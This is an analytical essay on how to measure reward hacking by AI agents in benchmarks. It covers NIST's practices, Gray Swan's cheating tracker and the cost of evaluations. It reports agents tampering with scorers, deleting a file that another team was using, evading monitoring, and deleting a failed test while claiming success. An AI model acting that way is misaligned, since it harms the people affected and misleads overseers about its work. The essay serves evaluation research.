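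NIST suggests three practices to evaluators: review transcripts for cheating, close loopholes and set clear rules in the prompt, and agree for each benchmark on what agents may use. All three serve their purpose of making capability scores more trustworthy, but none measures how often the model would have failed without cheating. Closing the loopholes also prevents evaluators from observing hacking, so measuring it requires additional runs with the loopholes left open.

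NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* explains that its transcripts came from older evaluations, so the models and the number of runs per task differ between benchmarks. This is a good reason not to interpret a difference between two of the benchmarks as an effect of difficulty.

In the research agenda that ends their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban call for benchmarks that change over time and resist contamination, reporting at attempt budgets fixed in advance, reporting standards that take governance into account, repeated tests of fixed model versions, and validation of safety measures based on a model's internals. Elsewhere they insist on explicit conditions and denominators. They also discuss saturation at length as a reason to distrust small differences in capability, but they don't mention that it can hide differences in hacking too.

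Two of its recommendations conflict. A fall in a developer's hacking rate could come from the new tasks if the tasks keep changing, or from the ceiling if they never change. The evaluator can keep some old tasks in each new set and run a few older models on it. If the older models' rates also fall on the new set, the change in tasks explains at least part of the fall.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each task, the test conditions, and every response with its scores, instead of only an average. Its OpenEval archive already holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. The paper discusses difficulty as a way to judge whether an item measures capability well, not as a limit on hacking rates. Still, publishing item-level data is the recommendation that would help most. A response in OpenEval can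 have several scores, so an evaluator could record separately whether it passed and whether it was a hack. If the archive also included sealed runs, readers could estimate q0 and q1 themselves.

Publishing the tasks would help future models memorize them. To report a hacking rate, evaluators would only need to publish the results of each run with a task number, a date and a difficulty estimate, and could keep the task text private.

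### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its AI safety tests. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark compares how often 20 models cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, at 62.8%.

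The tracker's main page defines its number as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This definition matters because Faisal reports the same number as cheating in "0.8% of scenarios", which would be a fifth of one scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which protects well against memorization. It also keeps a public changelog and has issued a second version of another benchmark, so it seems prepared to replace tasks.

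The main page doesn't report honest solve rates, any measure of difficulty, or positive controls. It describes the tasks as "ordinary", which suggests that the strongest models can do many of them honestly. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. How we interpret that run depends heavily on whether the agent could have freed the space properly.

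The number of tasks is small. Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios come from 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Some scenarios must have had more than five runs, because otherwise each model's score would be a multiple of 0.8 points, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. Extra runs reduce uncertainty less than extra scenarios would, and the uncertainty is considerable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

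The ranking is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than Astra on tasks like these. A company can use the ranking to choose an agent for similar work, because a model that rarely gets stuck on that work will also have fewer occasions to cheat.

The gap between the two models' hacking rates is weaker evidence about what they do when stuck. If Gemini 3.8 Flash hacks at least as often when stuck as when not, its hacking rate when stuck (q0) is at least 62.8%. Astra hacked in one of 125 runs, so its q0 could be that high only if it got stuck in at most about 1.3% of runs. If its true hacking rate were 4%, which that result would allow, the limit would be about 6%. A model as strong as Astra might conceivably solve 94% of ordinary tasks, so the gap makes an equal q0 unlikely but doesn't completely rule it out.

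Smaller gaps are much easier to explain by differences in how often models get stuck. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, about twice Opus 5.5's score. If it also got stuck twice as often, and neither model hacked without needing to, they would have the same q0. Gray Swan could check this by publishing sealed pass rates for each scenario, without revealing the tasks. Faisal says it already publishes its data by model and environment.

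### Costs

Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs, or $1.12 per run. At that price, an evaluation with one open run and five sealed runs of each of 120 tasks would cost about $800 per model. Most of the Terminal Bench tasks take a model less than 15 minutes, but tasks that take hours would cost far more. Ruling out a q0 above 5% takes ten times as many runs at s = 0.95 as at s = 0.5, so the harder tasks are cheaper overall as long as each run costs less than ten times as much.

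Finding hard tasks that aren't broken may be the larger expense. OpenAI found many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and 28 of Terminal Bench's 89 tasks were revised after a community review. A hard task is safest to use if a person or a stronger model has solved it in a sealed run, but when testing the strongest models, that usually means paying an expert to solve it. Deliberately impossible tasks are cheaper, but their drawback is that the honest response is to give up.

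Hard tasks may also differ from ordinary work in ways that affect hacking. For example, an agent working for a company would rarely find the finished solution in a folder next to the assignment. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

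Like any benchmark result, that 2% needs to be read alongside an honest solve rate. If agents misrepresented their success only when they were stuck, and they got stuck in 10% of sessions, then they misrepresented it in 20% of those sessions. If they got stuck in half of all sessions, the figure is 4%.
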